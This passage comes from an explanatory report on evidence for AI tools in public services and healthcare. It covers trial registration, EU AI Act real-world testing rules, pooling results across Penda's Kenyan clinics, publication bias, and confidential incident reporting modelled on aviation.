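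In another respect, the figure of ten is generous, because the OECD counted prospective studies as well as retrospective ones. A forecast of savings made before a launch was enough. The OECD also did not assess the quality of the studies, so a survey like the one behind the figure of 26 minutes a day would count as much as a randomised trial.

Half the countries (18) told the OECD that they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings. At least eight of them must therefore have done so without reporting a study of any specific use of their own. They may have relied on a supplier's estimate or on another country's evaluation, which can be reasonable. The OECD asks whether expectations and pressure guide adoption more than demonstrated value does, but this can't be determined from its survey, which did not collect the evidence that governments used.

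The same chapter presents several success stories without explaining how the results were measured. It reports that a Korean system for drafting procurement documents cut preparation time by 70%, and that an Icelandic chatbot handles 90% of citizens' correspondence. Those figures may be correct, but readers cannot tell whether the Korean officials timed real documents or estimated the saving. The chatbot's figure does not show how many people got the help they needed.

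According to the OECD, weak measurement is one reason so many government pilots never grow, because officials who can't tell whether a pilot succeeded can't justify extending it or decide to stop it. Its earlier report, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, also found that many government projects were still pilots and that weak measurement of results was a common barrier.

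The OECD recommends continuous monitoring and well-designed audits after launch, because checks before launch are not enough. It warns that a superficial audit can create false confidence. It suggests that governments start with an internal record of their AI uses and later make it public. OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* also recommends experimentation and impact assessment. In the 2026 study, only 11 of the 36 countries audited AI systems after deployment, while 14 required a risk assessment beforehand. The OECD is preparing a practical guide to measuring AI's impact, for individual projects and for whole governments.

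### What trial registration adds

A trial registry records a test before anyone knows the result. The researchers file the main outcome they plan to measure, the planned number of participants and the dates on a public website such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States opened in 2000. The site keeps dated earlier versions of each entry. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publishing a trial.

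Publishing a trial's plan in advance lets readers notice if researchers change the main outcome. In the Penda trial, AI Consult clearly improved doctors' ratings of the notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. PATH had published a plan with treatment failure as the main outcome, so readers can see that the trial did not establish its main effect. Without the published plan, the researchers could have presented the ratings as the main result and mentioned the failures near the end, and readers would have had no way to know.

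Registration also reveals trials that are never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on trials that companies had submitted when seeking approval. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which had failed or given unclear results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result, and only three were published as failed or unclear.

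In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. Turner and colleagues could calculate the true share, 51%, because the FDA's files also covered unpublished trials and included the plans companies had made beforehand.

A trial registry is useful even when some results stay secret, because it shows how many are missing. Suppose a registry lists 20 completed trials of an AI tool for writing medical notes, and 12 have been published, nine of them favourable. The published trials suggest a success rate of 75%, but the rate across all 20 could be anywhere from 45%, if all eight missing trials were unfavourable, to 85%, if all eight were favourable. Without the registry, a hospital would not know that the rate could be as low as 45%.

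*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) offers some evidence that registering trials changes what researchers report. It examined large American trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large drop, but registration was not the only thing that changed. For instance, ordinary heart treatment had improved, which left less for a new drug to add.

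### What registration cannot prevent

A trial's public plan only helps if somebody compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, in a project called COMPare. Only nine trials reported their outcomes as planned. The other 58 left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

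Researchers also fail to report results when the law requires it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov under American law. Results had appeared on time for about 41% of the trials, and had appeared at all for 64%. An unenforced rule therefore leaves many of the gaps the registry was supposed to close, although it makes them visible.

A vague plan lets researchers choose which results to emphasize. Otis and colleagues, for example, registered four versions of their main index, so they could concentrate on two of them. Readers can judge that choice only because the plan is public, but a stricter plan would have named one version.

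Registration cannot improve a poor measure or an undersized test. If OpenAI had registered its GPT-4o test with thumbs-ups as the main outcome, the update would still have passed. Registration also doesn't prove that the researchers hadn't looked at the data before registering. This is a particular problem for A/B tests because a company can run one for two days, see the result and then file a plan. The registry would need the start date from the company's own software, and someone independent would have to be able to check it.

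A company that runs thousands of A/B tests a year is unlikely to register each one publicly, because that would show competitors what it is working on. But it can keep an internal registry that locks each test's main metric and length before the first user enters. Meta's auditors could then compare each launch decision with the locked plan instead of reconstructing from chat sessions what an analyst had searched for.

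### EU rules for tests on real people

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions before a company sells it or anyone puts it into service. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. This description follows Articles 60 and 61 as adopted, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone planning a test needs the current text.

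The developer writes a testing plan covering objectives, methods, participants, places, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. The developer must also register the test in an EU database.

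The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, though it can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without explanation. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's predictions and decisions. The developer must report serious incidents to the authority and, at the end, the final outcomes.

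Smart Check would have struggled to meet these rules. The extra year its manager wanted would have taken the pilot past the maximum length. Consent would have been a bigger obstacle, because welfare applicants would find it hard to refuse a test when the office running it also decides on their payments.

Requiring consent also limits what such a test can show. People who know their application contains a false statement have a good reason to refuse, so a test on volunteers alone would include too few of the cases a fraud model is meant to find. The city would learn something about how often the model wrongly flags people who agreed, but little about how many incorrect applications it catches. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

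Very little of this becomes public. The database entry includes the developer's name, a short description of the system, a summary of the plan, and any suspension or early end, but only the authorities and the European Commission can see it unless the developer opens it to others. The Act does not require publication of the final outcomes reported under it. The authorities could therefore detect a changed outcome or an abandoned test, but a hospital in another country considering the same product could not.

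This secrecy protects companies that are still developing a product, and a developer may be more candid with a regulator than with its competitors. The medical profession faced the same objection and decided that patients who take part in a trial are owed a public record of it. That argument applies at least as strongly to people who take part in tests of a system that might later be used to decide their benefits.

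### Collections from many organisations

Some collections list AI systems and also gather evidence about them from many sources. The Health AI Register, started by researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, covers AI products for medical imaging. A product is eligible if it has a CE mark, which means that its maker declares it meets European rules and may sell it in Europe. The register links products to published research.

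Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for independent and company-funded studies of the 100 products then listed. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 products. Only 18 had evidence of a possible effect on clinical decisions, patients or costs, rather than on accuracy. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products and found that the share with at least one peer-reviewed study had risen from 36% to 66%.

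The register's main advantage over an ordinary literature review is that it starts from products on sale instead of published studies, so it shows which products have no published evidence. But it still depends on what researchers publish. If a hospital tried a product, found it useless and never wrote an article, the entry looks the same as if nobody had tried it.

The AI Incident Database has the opposite bias because it collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a public report, such as a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database has more than 1,000 incidents from many countries and industries. An allegation is enough for inclusion, so an entry is not proof that the AI caused the harm.

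Someone planning a pilot can use such a collection to look up how similar systems have gone wrong and choose guardrail metrics to match. But it cannot show how often they go wrong. If it contains ten incidents with chatbots that advise patients, the reader does not know whether hospitals were running 20 of these chatbots or 20,000, or how many incidents no journalist heard about. Government inventories could supply the number of public-sector systems, but only if agencies described the systems consistently enough to match them with the incidents.

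## Combining results from several organisations

A hospital can learn from a register that somebody else has tried a tool, but it also needs the trial's findings in a form it can compare with its own results. Even a company's own past tests can be hard to use. At Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, the lessons of old experiments were scattered across documents, program code, settings files and logs, so engineers built a store of past experiments for A/B Agent, the system that writes recommendation strategies, to search.

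### A store of past experiments

An old report often covers several changes, so a language model splits it into separate strategies. For each strategy, the store holds the reason for trying it, the exact settings, the conditions it depends on, the result and the known risks. Jiang and colleagues file each strategy by business area, part of the app, stage of the recommendation process and goal. When the agent receives a request, it searches for matching terms and similar mechanisms, then favours strategies whose categories are close to the request's. A strategy with the same stage and goal can therefore rank above one that only uses the same words.

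The agent stores failed experiments as well as successful ones. If it stored only successes, a failed idea would look untried and the agent might propose it again.

To measure what the store contributes, Jiang and colleagues had the agent write strategies for past tasks, using only experiments that came before each task. A separate language model scored the strategies:

| Set-up | AI-judged score |
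|---|---|
| A/B Agent with its full store | 8.13 |
| A/B Agent, store searched without the filing system | 6.82 to 6.88 |
| A/B Agent without the store | 6.39 |
| The same language model alone, no past experiments | 5.26 |
| The same language model with simple retrieval | 4.99 to 5.08 |

The first three rows cover short videos, and the last two are averages over three parts of the app. Without the store, the agent's score was 21% lower. But when a plain language model received past experiments through simple retrieval, which looks up similar text, its strategies got slightly worse. The judge scored them higher on supporting evidence but lower on correctness and completeness. This may be because an experiment can share many words with a request but come from a setting where different things work.

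These scores are weak evidence that the store increases sales, because Jiang and colleagues report no live test of either comparison. The judge's criteria include how well a strategy draws on past experiments, so an agent with a store may get credit for citing them even when they don't help. Oddly, removing one small part, such as the final sorting step, eliminated 1.4 of the 1.7 points the store had added. If the judge gives whole-number marks, 115 tasks could produce the full agent's averages but not those of the reduced versions, so it may have scored the reduced versions on different tasks.

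The agent's score rose only from 8.33 to 8.42 as the store grew from about 70 experiments to 576, though the tasks also changed. In two of the three parts of Kuaishou's app, about half of the agent's proposals drew on experiments from another part, and their lead over the plain model was as large as elsewhere. An organisation with a few dozen well-described tests might therefore already have a useful store. However, the parts of the app belong to one company and use the same software and measures, which would not be true of another organisation.

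### A record that another organisation could use

Kuaishou's engineers already know who uses the app and how it counts a sale. An outsider knows neither, so a shared record has to include this background. The entry below describes the trial of AI Consult at Penda's Kenyan clinics, using details from Agweyu and colleagues:

| Field | Entry for AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Automatic advice on each patient's notes, with green, yellow and red alerts |
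| Model and prompt | GPT-4o, May 2025 release, low-randomness setting; full prompt published |
| Setting and dates | 16 private urban clinics in and around Nairobi, April to July 2025 |
| Users | 103 clinical officers; 9,347 patients analysed, excluding emergencies and planned check-ups |
| Comparison | Randomly chosen officers with the same record software and the tool switched off |
| Outcome fixed beforehand | Treatment failure within 14 days |
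| Effect | Odds ratio 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |
| Harms | 27 hospital stays and 6 deaths across both groups; reviewers attributed none to the tool |
| Cost | $0.04 per patient for the model; no figure for software, training or staff time |
| Who checked it | Doctors who did not know the patient's group; an independent safety board |
| Interests | Two authors hold stock options in Penda; OpenAI gave computing credits and technical guidance |

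The prompt belongs in the record because the same model with different instructions is effectively a different product. Penda's prompt steers the model towards Kenyan treatment guidelines, so a clinic in Ghana would have to change it and could not then assume it would get the same results.

A description of the setting needs to include existing quality checks as well as the location. Penda already ran regular clinical audits and gave its officers feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suspect that this left the tool less to improve. A clinic without such checks might gain more from the tool, or it might gain less if its officers were less used to acting on feedback.

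The record should also mention faults in the test. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. It affected 45 visits, too few to matter much here, but the same fault could ruin a smaller trial.

An abandoned test should get the same kind of entry, with the reason it ended recorded instead of an effect. Each test also needs its own identification number. Without one, someone averaging the British Copilot pilots could easily count the Department for Business and Trade twice, once from its own report and once as one of the 12 bodies in the cross-government figure.

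### Partial pooling across 16 clinics

Once several sites have comparable records, an analyst can combine them. Each Penda clinic had about 12 treatment failures on average, far too few to judge the tool from one clinic alone. Treating all 16 clinics as one would give a more precise answer but hide any real differences between them.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates one site's effect by combining that site's own result with the average of all the sites, as Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, explain. The weight on the site's own result depends on two quantities. One is the standard error (SE) of that result. The other is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects between sites:

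site's estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average of all sites

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

This is the reliability formula used to predict the worth of highly rated research ideas, applied here to clinics. A clinic with thousands of failures has a small standard error, so its estimate stays close to its own result, while a small clinic's estimate moves most of the way to the average.

Agweyu and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio of 0.76 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.12) and a τ of 0.22 for the Penda clinics. They measured τ on the logarithmic scale because halving the odds and doubling them are equally large changes in opposite directions on that scale. A τ of 0.22 means about two-thirds of clinics should have a true odds ratio within a factor of 1.25 of the average, or between 0.61 and 0.95.

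Suppose one clinic reports a striking odds ratio of 0.41, with a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale. That is a realistic figure for a clinic with about 20 failures. The logarithm of 0.41 is −0.89 and that of 0.76 is −0.27, so:

w = 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.5²) = 0.16

estimate = 0.16 × (−0.89) + 0.84 × (−0.27) = −0.37

Converting back gives an odds ratio of about 0.69, so the best estimate is that the clinic cut the odds of failure by about 31%, rather than the 59% it appeared to. Penda would therefore be wrong to send managers to copy the clinic's methods based on that result alone.

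The published estimates for individual clinics already include this adjustment, which pulls each one towards an average that favours the tool. The estimates are therefore not independent, and the fact that 14 of the 16 favour the tool is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. If the tool did nothing, 16 independent results would split at least that unevenly only about 0.4% of the time, but that figure does not apply here.

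Partial pooling assumes that nobody could predict which sites would have larger effects before seeing the results. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It fails if, for example, half the clinics had no laboratory and the tool mostly recommended tests. In that case, the analyst should account for access to a laboratory before pooling the results.

### What a new clinic can expect

The pooled interval of 0.50 to 1.12 is a range for the average effect. The effect at a seventeenth clinic will differ from that average, so the range predicted for it has to account for both the uncertainty in the average and the variation between clinics.

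The interval for the average is 0.81 wide on the log scale. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.21. The two sources of uncertainty combine like this, using the formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*:

√(0.22² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30

The range extends 0.59 (1.96 × 0.30) either side of −0.27, which gives odds ratios from 0.42 to 1.37. In a clinic where treatment fails for 2% of patients, that means between 11 fewer and 7 more failures per 1,000 patients.

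A manager may find a probability easier to use. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the expected share of comparable settings with a worthwhile benefit or harm. With these figures, the tool would reduce failures in about 82% of similar clinics and cut the odds of failure by at least a quarter in just under half of them.

All of this treats τ as known, but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At 0.01, the new clinic's range is almost the same as the interval for the average. At 0.67, it runs from 0.19 to 3.0, which includes both very good and very bad results. Higgins and colleagues suggest replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few sites. For 16 clinics the multiplier is 2.14, which widens the range to 0.40 to 1.45. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* points out that even a range like this does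 not show how uncertain τ is, and recommends publishing the interval for τ as well.

The calculation also assumes that the seventeenth clinic resembles Penda's. The 16 clinics share management, a training programme and a computer system, so effects probably vary less between them than between separate organisations. The range of effects is likely to be wider for a public hospital in another country, and only trials in other organisations can show how much wider.

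### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose five clinics test a new letter, and bookings change by +6, +4, +2, 0 and −2 percentage points. The average gain is 2 points. If the last two clinics don't report their results, the reported average doubles to 4. The three remaining results also lie closer together, so τ looks smaller. A sixth clinic reading these records would expect too large a gain and be too confident about it.

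In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes to letters, forms and reminders, like the clinic's friendlier letter. On average, the changes raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest arose because the journals covered different kinds of nudges.

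A complete record from two organisations was therefore more informative than a larger literature that left out the failures. An organisation that can't get every record should at least ask how many tests each contributor started.

Complete records can still give misleading estimates if the first sites are unusual. Allcott (2015) studied site selection using the American trials of energy letters. The first ten sites saved an average of 1.7% of their electricity, and the next 101 saved 1.26%. Depending on the method, predictions based on the first ten were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, or about a third to a half of the true saving.

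### Outcomes that do not match

Hospitals have tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, more widely than most AI tools. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) still found only three studies whose figures for the share of staff with burnout could be pooled. The review used no results from two large deployments, one with more than 3,000 clinicians, because neither had used a validated measure of workload or burnout as a main outcome.

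In the three studies, the odds of burnout were about half as high after people started using the scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.86). But the range for a new site is 0.06 to 3.82. The studies did not disagree with each other, but three studies give very little information about how much sites vary, so the range is wide. All three compared the same people before and after, and the review's scribe users were mostly volunteers. If enthusiasm made the results look better at every site, averaging them would not remove that bias.

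The same word can refer to different measures. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 doctors, measured burnout with a survey called the Mini-Z, according to HealthDay (2025). Other studies used the Professional Fulfillment Index. An analyst can convert both scores to standard deviations, but that assumes the two surveys measure the same thing.

It is better for organisations to agree first on which outcomes to measure. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes how researchers followed more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US hospitals. Using the same measures at each hospital, they found that scribe users spent 16 minutes less a day on notes and 13 minutes less in the record system overall. The scribes were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may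 be because scribe users were keener or busier than other clinicians. But the five hospitals' figures can be combined, and a sixth hospital could use the same definitions.

### Old models and copied tests

By the time the Penda results appeared in 2026, OpenAI had released several models newer than the one in the trial, so Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark". Evidence from an older model is still useful after the supplier changes the model, but it should count for less. One way to do this is to add the model change as a third source of uncertainty. If a new model could plausibly shift the odds ratio by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction (0.3 on the log scale), the range for a new clinic widens from 0.42–1.37 to 0.33–1.75.

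Some findings probably stay valid longer than others. A new model that gave better advice would make the trial's estimate of harmful alerts out of date. But the finding that officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts depends partly on their workload and habits, which a software update does not change.

A partial update need not involve patients. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes from the trial together with the model's advice. A clinic could run a newer model on the same notes and ask doctors to compare the two sets of advice without telling them which model wrote which. If the doctors found little difference, the clinic could rely more on the old result as a guide to the new model. If they found the new advice much better, the clinic would have a reason for a new trial, but no proof that patients would recover more often.

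Copying causes a different problem. Ten hospitals that borrow the same prompt, the same questionnaire and the same flawed way of timing a task will make the same mistakes. Their agreement then looks like confirmation. The design effect, which adjusted for patients sharing a clinical officer, also applies here. If the errors of ten sites have a correlation of 0.5, the ten provide as much information as:

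10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent sites

Copying a good outcome measure makes results comparable. A group of sites could therefore share the definition of the outcome but test more than one prompt and have different people collect the data.

### Why organisations keep results to themselves

A company that publishes a test result helps its competitors, even if the test failed, because they can then avoid the same expense. Even a hospital with no competitors has to pay someone to write the record, while other hospitals get most of the benefit.

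Liability is a stronger deterrent to recording harms. If a hospital records a dangerous recommendation, a patient may use that record as evidence in a lawsuit. A failed pilot can also bring public officials bad press, which successful projects rarely do.

Contracts and privacy rules also limit how results can be combined, though less than people often assume. Opower, the company behind the energy letters, could not give Allcott household data from many of its later sites because of its contracts with the power companies. Instead, it calculated each site's average effect and standard error, the only two numbers partial pooling needs from each site, using code both sides had agreed on. Allcott still had to trust Opower to run the code correctly and leave nothing out.

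### A trusted intermediary

The aviation industry has used the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share embarrassing information since 1976. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA, the space agency, runs it so that reporters do not have to admit mistakes directly to their regulator. Under the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, the FAA will not use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and criminal offences. Reporters can also avoid a penalty for some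 violations if they file within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years.

NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives a total of more than two million reports submitted to the system, and Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* gives a current rate of 100,000 a year. By 2017, ASRS staff had used the reports to issue more than 6,350 alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports.

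A similar body could collect harms and near misses from trials of AI tools, remove the names and warn other users of the same tool. It would face two difficulties that aviation largely avoids. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot, but a regulator's promise can't stop a patient from suing a hospital. Keeping the hospital's reports out of court takes a law, such as the American act of 2005 that protects certain safety reports. Reports would also be harder to anonymise, because thousands of pilots fly the same route but perhaps only three hospitals use a particular AI tool for stroke patients. The details that another hospital needs to judge whether a result applies to it may be enough to identify the hospital that reported it.

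Voluntary reports, like entries in the AI Incident Database, cannot show how often a tool goes wrong or how well it works. To estimate benefit, the intermediary would need a list of every test its members start and the result of each. It could then publish the pooled effect and τ while keeping each member's result confidential. Members would have a reason to contribute if only contributors could see the detailed comparisons.

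### Delayed release and conditions on money

Delaying the release of data protects a company's lead. Agweyu and colleagues, whose concern is patient privacy, promise to deposit their anonymised data within 12 months of publication and let qualified researchers apply for access earlier. A year's wait matters more for an AI tool than for a drug, because the tool may have changed by then.

The parts of a record therefore need different publication dates. An organisation could announce a test when it starts, report serious harms at once, and publish the effect within three months of the end. It could withhold prompts and exact settings, which competitors would most like to copy, for a year. The announcement at the start is essential because a delay does not reduce liability or embarrassment, and a failure is easy to forget after 12 months.

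Funders and buyers can do more than any voluntary scheme to get results reported. Turner and colleagues could find the unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies had to submit them to get approval. A health service buying AI licences for hundreds of thousands of staff could similarly require the supplier to list every known trial of the product, including those that customers abandoned. It could also refuse any contract that stops it from publishing its own results. A research funder could hold back the last tenth of a grant until the record is complete.

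Such conditions work only if somebody enforces them, as the late and missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov show. Withholding money is easier than collecting a fine, because the funder only has to wait. But a supplier might respond by discouraging rigorous trials to avoid bad results. A buyer can counter this by paying less for an untested product, or by making the first year's purchase conditional on a randomised comparison. A single clinic has too little bargaining power to demand either, but several clinics buying together may have enough.
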